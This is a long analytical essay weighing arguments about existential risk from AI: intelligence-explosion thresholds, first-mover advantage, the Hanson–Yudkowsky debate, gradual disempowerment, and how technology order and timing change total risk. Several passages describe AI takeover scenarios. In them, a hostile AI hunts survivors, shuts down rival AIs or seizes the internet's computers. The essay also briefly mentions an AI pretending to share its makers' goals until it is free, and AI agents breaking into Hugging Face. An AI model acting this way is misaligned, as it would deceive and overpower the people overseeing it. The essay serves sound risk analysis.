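Yudkowsky made the narrower claim that whoever builds the first machine above some threshold of intelligence would have to get it right on the first try. Bostrom's claim is nearly true by definition, because a disaster that people could recover and learn from would not be existential. Yudkowsky's is a prediction about how AI will develop, and it could be wrong.

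### Good's explosion and Fermi's reactor

The idea of a threshold goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

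Bostrom described the same loop in 2002, starting from a person. If engineers copied somebody's mind into a computer, the copy might work out how to make itself smarter, and the smarter version might be better at making the next improvement. If this happened suddenly, one mind could become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly the same, and it could then stop anyone else from doing the same.

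In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky explained why he expected this loop to be stronger than earlier ones. Science has helped people make further discoveries, but their brains are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago. An AI might rewrite the part of itself that makes discoveries. He offered the history of the first nuclear reactor as a reply to readers who doubted this because AI research was so slow.

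In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as fantasy. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago later stacked layers of uranium and graphite until the pile could sustain a chain reaction. Whether it could depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942 his team drew out the last control rod in steps until k was 1.0006, and the neutron count began to double every two minutes.

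The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, but once the pile passed the threshold, nuclear physics set the speed of the reaction. Yudkowsky thought AI could likewise take decades to build and then improve very quickly. He also stressed the difference between an AI in which each self-improvement leads to 0.9994 more on average and one in which it leads to 1.0006. At 0.9994, one improvement eventually produces about 1,700 in all (1/0.0006) and the process stops. At 1.0006, the total grows without limit, and after 12,000 rounds each round produces about 1,300 times as many improvements as the first.

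This comparison borrows its central idea from nuclear physics, one of the hazards Yudkowsky was trying to distinguish AI from, so runaway feedback can't be what makes AI different in kind. Fermi's reactor is also an example of people getting something right on the first try. His theory predicted where the threshold was, and he approached it slowly with control rods ready. It also helped that a small fraction of the neutrons, fewer than 1 in 100, emerge about ten seconds late. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

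AI researchers have no calculation like Fermi's, but the need to run experiments may slow an AI down much as delayed neutrons slowed his chain reaction. An AI testing a new design has to wait for the experiment to finish, however fast it computes.

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump, some of which do not depend on self-improvement. Natural selection enlarged the brains of human ancestors gradually, but their abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards, from living in caves to building skyscrapers. A company with a promising prototype might also raise enough money to run it on a thousand times more hardware. He thought sharp jumps were likely, but he also argued that designers should assume them as a precaution, as he did for his rule about absolute power.

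### Why a small lead might be enough

A fast jump is also dangerous because of what Yudkowsky called a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first passes a key threshold. He gave two conditions for this effect. If the first AI past the threshold is hostile or indifferent, it would have to be able to wipe out humanity, since otherwise people could survive the mistake and try again. If it is friendly, it would have to be able to stop later AIs from wiping out humanity or find some other way to keep people safe, since otherwise one success would not be enough.

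A small lead might matter a great deal if AI improves quickly. Suppose one project is three months ahead of another. If both projects' machines double in ability every year, the leader's is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every week, it is about 8,000 times as capable (2^13). Yudkowsky imagined a machine that gains fast physical tools only six hours before its rival and uses them to shut the rival down. In another of his scenarios, the first AI to take over the internet's computers keeps everyone else from using them.

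His historical example was the human species, which is now far more powerful than chimpanzees although the two are close relatives. The example shows how much a difference in intelligence can eventually matter. It is weaker evidence that a lead of days or months would be decisive, because the human lead built up over a very long time and other human species survived alongside ours for much of it.

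### Strategies and the deck of cards

Whether there is a first-mover effect determines how many people have to cooperate to prevent a disaster. Yudkowsky sorted strategies on that basis.

| Strategy | Who has to cooperate | When it could work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One group with enough talent and money | One friendly AI can protect everybody |
| Majoritarian | Most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's states | No single AI can cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of friendly AIs can hold off the rest |
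| Unanimous | Everyone able to build the technology | It cannot, because somebody will refuse |

He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard but far easier than changing world politics. He also thought people kept proposing unanimous strategies even though these could not work. His own plan was local and required somebody to make the first powerful AI friendly. If no sudden jump occurred, people could switch to making most AIs friendly, perhaps with laws that required researchers to publish their safety methods or punished those whose machines did damage.

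He most feared a case in which any single AI could destroy humanity and no AI could prevent others from being dangerous. Building AIs would then be like dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs must eventually turn up.

Suppose 20 independent projects each have a 5% chance of an uncorrectable failure. The chance that at least one fails this way is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the first success protects people from all the other projects, only the first project matters, and the total chance of such a failure is 5%. However, this protection might be uncertain.

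| Chance that each success protects people from all later projects | Total chance of an uncorrectable failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

The 64% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the projects are independent. If all 20 used the same method, and the only danger was a 5% chance that the method was fatally flawed, the total risk would be 5% even without any protection. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a similar objection to Bostrom's later image of invention as drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one. If the draws are independent, no technology can make later ones safer, which is a poor description of technological progress.

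Learning can provide much of the benefit of protection. If each success taught researchers enough to halve the risk of the next project, the total risk for all 20 would be about 10%. But a group that hurried to be first might raise its own risk from 5% to 30%, and the total would then be 30% even if protection afterwards were perfect. The local strategy is therefore good only if the group that wins the race is also careful.

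Some people later questioned whether the plan was wise. In an exchange in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one participant saw a strong case that warnings about AI had sped up its development, though the warnings had also helped build the field of AI safety research. Another suggested that raising human intelligence would have been a better investment.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares similar present-day options: cooperation among developers, a push by one side for a strategic advantage, and a worldwide moratorium. It favours cooperation if there is plenty of time and the technical problem is fairly easy. The case for seeking an advantage is stronger when time is short and international cooperation looks unlikely, which is also when a developer would be most tempted to rush.

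### What survivors could do

A failure is final only if nobody can recover from it. Bostrom thought people might survive an all-out nuclear war but was unsure whether they would rebuild an advanced civilisation, because earlier generations may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. Good records of past technology would help them rebuild. A pandemic would leave mines, libraries and power stations intact but might leave too few people to run them.

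A hostile AI could search for survivors, which fallout and viruses cannot do. People on a remote island can wait for radiation to fade or an outbreak to end, but a hostile AI would have an instrumental reason to find them if they might one day build a rival machine. The AI could also let them live but prevent them from ever regaining control, which would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

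Finality isn't unique to AI, however. A collapse of the vacuum would leave no survivors. People could also suppress survivors. Bostrom described a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to make itself permanent, and the winners of a war could hunt down the losers. An AI catastrophe would differ from most nuclear and biological ones because survivors might face an opponent that was more intelligent than they were and did not die of old age.

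An AI failure also has to be large to be impossible to correct. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people investigated the attack and developers could change their safeguards. Yudkowsky's argument allows for any number of correctable failures like this one. It requires only that at some point failures can no longer be corrected, and that people may not know in advance where that point is.

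### Hanson's case for many small gains

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson defended his doubts about a sudden takeover by asking readers to imagine a company that claims to have found tools for making better tools. The company expects to improve so quickly that it will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Most investors would be sceptical, and Hanson asked why they should treat a small AI project differently.

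Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart hoped that his team would use better computer tools to build still better ones. Many of his ideas eventually spread around the world, but they didn't give his laboratory a runaway lead. Hanson expected AI to develop the same way, through many modest improvements that firms would buy, copy and combine. A leader that kept everything secret would lose access to what its rivals had learned.

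Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools helped Engelbart's team with some tasks but didn't improve their brains, which still did most of the hard thinking. If an AI improved the part of itself that did the thinking, the gain would apply to every later step. It could also use its discoveries without selling them, and parts from one AI might not work in another with a different design.

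The dispute is partly about quantities, as both sides recognised. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed that each side write down a curve showing how much further intelligence it expects from a given investment of intelligence, so that people could check which curves history already contradicted. So far, competition between AI companies looks more like Hanson's picture. The three most capable models in the 2026 shutdown tests came from two rival companies. But neither company had an AI that could do all its research, so the tests don't show what would happen if one had.

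### Safety in numbers

If Hanson is right, people might do better to keep power spread out than to look for one perfectly friendly AI. A single machine that protects everyone is a single point of failure, and whoever controls it has no rival to restrain them. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for speeding up defensive technologies, such as better computer security and protection against disease, while avoiding any concentration of power. Hanson trusted law more than shared values. AIs that rely on contracts and property with one another might respect human property too, since breaking the rules for one group would make those rules less dependable for everyone.

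The main reply comes from Yudkowsky's conditions for a majoritarian strategy. Many AIs can balance one another only if defenders can stop an attack before it does irreparable damage. A thousand friendly AIs would be little help if a single hostile one could release an unstoppable pathogen. He thought people could not choose whether such an attack was possible, any more than they could choose the speed of light. That goes too far, because people can limit the damage one attacker can do by preparing defences such as vaccine stocks and well-protected computers.

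Hanson's point about law has a different problem. AIs could keep reliable rules among themselves and exclude people, as colonial powers often upheld their own citizens' property rights while taking land from others. People would be safer while AIs needed something from them.

### Losing control by degrees

A few writers think humanity could lose control permanently without any machine making a decisive first move. In work from 2024 and 2025, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted "decisive" AI risks, in which a superintelligence takes over, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and weakened institutions, add up and worsen one another until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

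*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a different account, in which no AI has to deceive anyone or seize anything. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need participants. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even when nobody sets out to protect their interests. If AI gradually replaces them in these roles, their influence will shrink, and they may find it harder to correct the systems they live under.

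One objection is that a slow process leaves time to notice and correct it. Voters could tax automated companies, and governments could reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and his colleagues answered that competition puts whoever holds back at a disadvantage. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind other states. Similarly, people have measured climate change for decades and still responded too slowly. But they have responded to some extent, so the argument supports a serious risk better than an inevitable loss.

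In these accounts, a failure could still be permanent, but not everything depends on the first try. People would get many chances to correct the process and would fail only if they missed nearly all of them. This outcome resembles Bostrom's "whimper". If these accounts are right, AI is less different from other long-term problems, such as environmental damage, than Yudkowsky believed.

### The 2025 restatement

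Yudkowsky made the single-try argument again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued that developers can test a machine only while it is too weak to defeat humanity, but that its goals matter most once it is strong enough to do so. However many tests it passes before then, people may not survive the first one after. They compared this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair after launch.

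Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book relies on this sharp change without properly arguing for a sudden intelligence explosion. If AI improves gradually, each system is only slightly stronger than the one before, and what developers learn from one should largely apply to the next. Supporters of the book reply that even gradual progress has to cross the point at which a machine could win. That is true, but it doesn't show that the crossing would surprise developers. A probe that flew a little further on each of a hundred trips, and returned for repairs after each one, would be much safer than one that left for good on its first flight.

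In its review, Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, declined to judge much of the argument because so many experts disagree. The reviewers accepted that psychological pressures, including a fear of missing out, were driving companies to act recklessly. They were less hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone could stop this.

The book called for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, the kind of strategy Yudkowsky seems to have once thought impossible. In 2008 he had written that regulators could not control computers as they controlled plutonium, because the ingredients of AI were already everywhere, even in dishwashers. The most powerful systems now need huge numbers of specialised chips, so a few large states might be able to enforce a halt without everyone's consent. That could become harder if the computing power needed for a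 given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, since a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two in ten years.

### Whether AI research now feeds on itself

By 2026 AI was helping to build AI, and researchers had begun to measure the strength of this feedback. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) warned that full recursive self-improvement, in which systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of people losing control.

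*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what the loop would require. Its model starts with the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements. If efficiency rises by 1% while the number of researchers and chips stays the same, improvements arrive ε% faster. The table assumes that ε is constant and that the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

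| ε | Time for each doubling compared with the one before | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 |
| 1 | The same | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 |

Cunningham and his colleagues call the process a self-sustaining acceleration if ε is above 1. If ε is 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years, so something would have to slow the process before then. Fermi's reactor belongs in the middle row because its neutron count doubled at a constant rate. An intelligence explosion would therefore need stronger feedback than a chain reaction.

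I. J. Good was too confident when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. A machine might be able to design a better one, but each further improvement could be harder. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones has been well below the level needed for such an explosion. AI adds another path to one, because the AI that researchers are improving can also do research.

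To test whether this path is strong enough, Cunningham and his colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the general ability of AI models. They estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual figure had been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, and they thought it was rising.

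Both figures are rough. They get the 15% threshold by assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. One estimate they cite is a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. If only that changes, the threshold falls to 1/(6.5 × ln 10/ln 3), or about 7%, which is below the 9%. Here 6.5 is their estimate of how strongly ability responds to efficiency. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

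An acceleration could also stop. If training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI almost eliminates the computing power needed for one, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at persuasion, laboratory work or anything else it would need to overpower people. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found no overwhelming evidence for such limits in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), a note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

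In direct tests, agents still seemed to find mainly the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compared an agent to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, six AI models that started from a recent record made only small contributions. This was a hard test because earlier contestants had already found most of the easy improvements, but frontier research also starts from work that people have already improved.

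Even so, use of agents was rising quickly. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described in September shows the median researcher's daily spending on them rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. OpenAI's willingness to pay this much is some evidence that researchers found the agents useful, but the chart doesn't measure how many discoveries they made.

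Even a self-sustaining acceleration would not settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. If several companies speed up together, each may stay within a few months of the others, as Hanson would expect. But when abilities double faster, a lead of a few months means a larger gap in ability. The leader's advantage then depends on how quickly rivals can copy its discoveries, which the published figures on research productivity do not measure.

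## Why the order in which technologies arrive was held to favour AI work

If the first superintelligence could decide humanity's future by itself, a well-designed one could also protect people from other dangers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought this further distinguished AI from the hazards listed alongside it. Dismantling a nuclear bomb removes one bomb, and a smallpox vaccine does not prevent influenza, but Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an AI smarter than humans could help people both eradicate diseases and avert long-term nuclear risks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both concluded that if superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology were coming anyway, people should try to get superintelligence first.

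### Protective technologies first

In 2002 Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but may be able to change how fast it develops and which technologies come before it. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Nielsen (2024) pointed out that the idea is older than the term.

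In biology, the policy would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it would mean deploying defences before many states or groups could attack. Bostrom accepted that, as a last resort, a coalition might have to use force to stop dangerous nanotechnology from spreading before defences were ready.

Bostrom thought a few technologies were especially worth promoting because they would help against many threats, and superintelligence was one of them. It could advise people on policy and speed up nanotechnology research, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed one main exception, for people who thought it important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds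 into computers, since nanotechnology would make that much easier.

His list of broadly protective technologies also included surveillance, which a repressive world government could use to stay in power. A technology can therefore reduce some existential risks and increase others, and this is true of AI too.

A year later Bostrom put the argument more simply. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks in any case. If nanotechnology comes first, they will have to survive both. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

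In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky called the question of whether AI or nanotechnology should come first "something of a trick question", because the answer has little to do with which is more dangerous. He asked instead whether either technology would help people deal with the other, and answered that AI would help them deal with nanotechnology, but not the reverse.

### What the order does to the total risk

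Suppose nanotechnology and AI each carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, people have an 80% chance of surviving it and then an 80% chance of surviving AI, so the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If AI comes first and would remove the danger from nanotechnology if it went well, the total risk is only the 20% from AI.

Yudkowsky's argument holds even if AI is much more dangerous than nanotechnology. Suppose the risk from AI is 40% and the risk from nanotechnology is 5%. The total risk is then 40% if AI comes first and 43% (1 − 0.95 × 0.6) if nanotechnology does. People have to face the 40% in either order, so it is better to develop AI first and avoid the 5% from nanotechnology.

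But this assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If waiting gave researchers time to cut the risk from AI from 40% to 10%, the total risk would be 40% if AI came first and 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% if nanotechnology came first, which reverses the conclusion. The argument also assumes that a successful AI would make nanotechnology safer.

| Assumptions | Total risk with AI first | Total risk with nanotechnology first |
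|---|---|---|
| Each carries 20%, and AI removes the nanotechnology risk | 20% | 36% |
| Each carries 20%, and AI halves the nanotechnology risk | 28% | 36% |
| Each carries 20%, and AI doubles the nanotechnology risk | 52% | 36% |
| Waiting cuts AI risk from 40% to 10%, and AI removes the nanotechnology risk of 20% | 40% | 28% |

Yudkowsky thought that getting nanotechnology first might make AI more dangerous. Nanotechnology could provide enormously powerful computers, which would let people build an AI with less understanding but would not make it easier to make the AI friendly. If this raised the risk from AI from 20% to 30%, the combined risk from both technologies would be 44% instead of 36%.

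Dangerous nanotechnology might also not arrive during the wait. If the chance of its arriving were only 1 in 10, its contribution in the last row would fall from 20% to 2%, and waiting would carry a total risk of about 12%. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on how soon people expect dangerous nanotechnology.

### From racing to stopping

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and wrote that "we need to outrace nanotechnology". He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. To get there, he proposed an open-source project and a new AI industry, and he thought supporters should be ready to fight or evade AI regulation.

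He also planned for nanotechnology arriving first. Some people might survive a nanotechnological war in space stations, and programmers could design an AI in advance to run on the powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible, whose brute force would make up for the design's lack of intelligence. He considered this the single most effective way to prepare for that outcome, but by 2006 he counted extra computing power as a danger.

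Others doubted the deadline. On a mailing list at about the same time, one correspondent told Yudkowsky that even a fairly specialised nanotechnological assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps. More than 25 years later, nobody has built the replicators that he hoped AI would precede.

Yudkowsky later recalled that he had started out hostile to any suggestion that technology has risks as well as benefits. By 2006 he still wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, but he meant an AI that its makers knew how to make friendly. The arithmetic supports faster work on making AI friendly in every row of the table, but faster work on AI in general in only some rows.

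Bostrom also became more cautious about speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, describes his distinction between two kinds of risk. A "state risk", such as the risk of nuclear war, builds up for as long as people remain in a situation. A "step risk" comes from making a transition, such as building a superintelligence. Bostrom judged the state risks before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. He therefore thought fast progress in computer hardware, which would bring AI sooner, was broadly undesirable.

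A simple model shows how much this judgement matters. Let h be the yearly state risk and p the risk from building AI, which falls at a rate r as safety research continues. After a wait of T years, the chance of avoiding both dangers is e^(−hT) × (1 − p). Each further year of waiting lowers this chance by a fraction of about h through exposure to the state risk, and raises it by a fraction of about rp/(1 − p) by making AI safer, so the best time to build AI is when p has fallen to h/(h + r). Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, attributes a similar model to Binder. The table assumes that p starts at 40% and falls at 10% a year, and that a successful AI ends the state risk.

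| Yearly state risk | Best time to build AI | AI risk at that time | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | After 30 years | 2% | 8% |
| 2% | After 9 years | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | Now | 40% | 40% |

Two people who agree completely about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about how long to wait before building it. One who expects nanotechnology to destroy the world within a few years is in the bottom row and should hurry, while one who thinks the present situation fairly safe is in the top row and should wait for decades. The long wait helps only if safety research keeps lowering p, because otherwise waiting just adds state risk.

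By 2023 Yudkowsky did not expect researchers to work out within a few years how to give AI the goals its makers intend, and he wanted to shut down AI development. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, wrote that Yudkowsky had "dramatically changed his mind". He was still asking which technology would help with the other, but he now hoped that people could first make themselves smarter and then deal with AI. In his 2008 chapter he had agreed that enhancing human intelligence would make friendly AI easier to build, but had doubted that it would come in time. Bostrom noted that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

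### A new argument for speed

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a different case for speed, based mainly on ageing and disease. He considered only the interests of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumed that a superintelligence could develop treatments that kept everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it would kill everyone with probability x, then launching it now gives people more expected years of life than never doing so when

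(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. If the treatments added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom let people choose a launch date, the best date in his model often involved some delay. He expected researchers to progress fastest on safety just after they had an advanced system to study. For many of the values he tried, the best plan was therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He warned that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

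That plan requires developers to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing, so it works only if somebody can enforce the pause. The argument also leaves out future generations. People who might gain 1,360 years of life may accept a 97% risk of extinction, but that risk includes the loss of everyone who would have lived after them. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he had set aside how to minimise existential risk, and that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider other important factors.

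### Whether AI protects people before it endangers them

The original argument compares a world without superintelligence with one that has a friendly superintelligence. Before superintelligence arrives, people may spend years with AI that can help somebody build weapons but can't protect everyone from them. If this weaker AI raised the yearly risk of catastrophe from engineered disease from 0.1% to 1%, the total risk over ten years would be about 10% instead of 1%. A superintelligence that arrived after such a catastrophe could not undo it.

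Bostrom suggested in a recent paper that AI a little short of the most advanced kind could spread the ability to make new and deadlier biological weapons, control huge swarms of drones, disrupt politics or trigger a major war. It could also help to find new medicines, but these would have to go through clinical trials and reach people around the world before they saved many lives. He concluded that a sudden change in death rates at that stage would more likely be a rise, and saw this as a reason to keep any pause short. The same risk could equally be a reason to delay the dangerous stage until defences were ready.

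Yudkowsky had similarly observed in his chapter that defences can lag behind weapons. Armies had guns centuries before they had bulletproof vests, and people used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. He used these examples to explain why defending against nanotechnology would be hard, but the same pattern could hold for weapons developed with the help of AI.

Faster research also leaves less time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine a century of discoveries compressed into a decade. The century from 1925 to 2025 brought both penicillin and the atomic bomb. Countries agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. At ten times the speed, they would have had a little over two years to negotiate it.

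### Biological and nuclear risk

Researchers have begun to measure whether current AI helps people do biological work. In one randomised trial with 153 novices, those who could use AI models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better on the main measure than those who could not.

This is evidence against a very large effect, at least for novices using those models, but a trial of this size could easily miss a smaller one. If AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial that divided 153 people evenly between the two conditions would find a statistically significant difference less than half the time. The trial also can't show how much newer models would help, or how much AI would help a trained biologist.

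Developers have been more cautious in deciding which models need stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having high capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. These judgements are consistent with the trial, because the developers were asking whether they could rule out a dangerous level of help, and a result that is not statistically significant does not rule that out.

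Developers can also apply differential development within AI by withholding help that would be useful mainly for weapons while supporting work on vaccines and sensors. This is harder when the same knowledge serves both purposes, or when other developers release similar models without restrictions. As with Bostrom's nanobots, a single breach might cause a catastrophe.

Nuclear risk could also rise before AI becomes protective. In 2003 Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. A government that believed a rival was about to build such a machine might therefore attack while its own missiles still worked. In 2002 Bostrom had described a similar danger in an arms race between states with nanotechnology, which he called "crisis instability" because each side would have a strong incentive to strike first. With AI, the fear of being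 disarmed could create that incentive even if neither side ever built a superintelligence.

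## From a difference in kind to first place among risks

People could want superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology without thinking it the more dangerous of the two. Yudkowsky went further and wrote that smarter-than-human intelligence was probably the most dangerous risk humanity faced. He had argued that AI could pursue goals, defeat containment, pose risks that can't be estimated from past cases, and fail in a way that leaves no second chance. Even if all four claims are true, they don't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is, and ranking hazards requires some view on that.

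### What a ranking has to compare

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) again measured a risk by its scope, severity and probability, and counted all future generations in the scope. If a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, the future would hold about 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average (10^16 × 10^−8).

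This is a reason to work on existential risk in general, but it doesn't favour one hazard over another. Preventing a 1% chance of extinction by nuclear war is worth as much as preventing a 1% chance of extinction by AI. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb was to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone following it would look for the work that lowers total risk most, which might not be work on the largest hazard. Bostrom listed advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence together as examples of technologies that could carry significant existential risks, and did not put AI first.

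The four claims about AI don't settle the order either, because they mostly concern what would happen once somebody had built a dangerous machine.

### The premises in between

Vold and Harris set out the argument about loss of control premise by premise and concluded only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. That conclusion would hold whether the chance of catastrophe was one in ten or one in a million, and they made clear they were not trying to assign a probability.

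To rank AI first among risks, people also have to believe that somebody will build such a machine, that this will happen fairly soon, that its goals will probably be bad, and that work done now can help. Timing matters because a machine that nobody could build for 300 years would add nothing to this century's risk, and researchers today would know too little about its design to reduce the danger much.

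The evidence on timing is mixed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But researchers may find new approaches, so the 76% did not necessarily expect general intelligence to take a century. Brookings also saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. That judgement was soon out of date. By the following summer, OpenAI's researchers were spending heavily on agents, although the agents still seemed to find mainly the easier improvements.

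The premise about bad goals has also become harder to judge. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pointed out that people's values differ too, so an AI whose goals fell within the human range might produce a future no worse, on average, than one chosen by other people. She compared learning values to learning faces. A program trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose, though a child drawing a face from memory might. The early stories about paperclips and mathematics imagined a mistake like the child's, in which a person writes down a goal and forgets something essential.

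In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly noted that language models had read about a trillion words, including a great deal of human moral judgement. He thought the difficulty was now making them care about ethics, rather than giving them enough information about it. Grace saw the same problem in her comparison, in which a machine could learn what people want and pretend to share their goals until it was free to pursue its own, which might be almost anything.

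### Two answers from one calculation

Suppose an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years requires four steps. This table gives an invented probability for each step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Early claim that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence | 80% | 50% | None |
| It is misaligned | 30% | 10% | Goal pursuit, in part |
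| People fail to contain or correct it in time | 30% | 10% | Weak containment |
| The result is final | 50% | 10% | No second chance |
| **All four steps** | **3.6%** | **0.05%** | |

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000. With the higher estimates, AI is 36 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and with the lower ones it is half as dangerous. The two totals differ by a factor of 72, although the estimates for any single step differ by no more than a factor of 5. Two people could therefore agree about how a misaligned superintelligence would behave and still disagree about whether AI or nuclear war is the greater risk.

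Someone who thought the two columns equally likely to be right would put the risk from AI at about 1.8%, far above the nuclear figure. AI ranks above nuclear war as long as they give the higher column more than about a 1.4% chance of being right. This is a strong reason not to dismiss AI just because a low estimate seems more plausible. But the same reasoning applies to nuclear war. A 5% chance that the true nuclear risk was 4% would raise the overall nuclear estimate from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

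The steps also affect one another. If engineers have failed to give a machine the goals they intended, they probably don't understand it well, so they may also struggle to correct it. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the chances of the last three steps are 50%, 50% and 90%, and if it is easy, they are all 10%. The averages are still 30%, 30% and 50%, as in the higher column, but the total rises to about 9% because the bad outcomes tend to occur together.

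Other connections lower the risk. People who could see that a machine was hard to control might decide not to build it. If they built one 60% of the time in the hard case and every time in the easy case, they would still build one 80% of the time on average, but the total risk would fall from about 9% to 6.8%. Early failures could also warn developers in time to correct later systems.

Even the form of the question can change the answer. Estimating risk by listing many things that must all go wrong tends to produce a low probability. Asking what must go right can produce a much higher one. If avoiding disaster requires four independent safeguards to hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. People may find the probabilities assigned to the individual steps reasonable in both cases until they see the results.

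### How AI moved up the list

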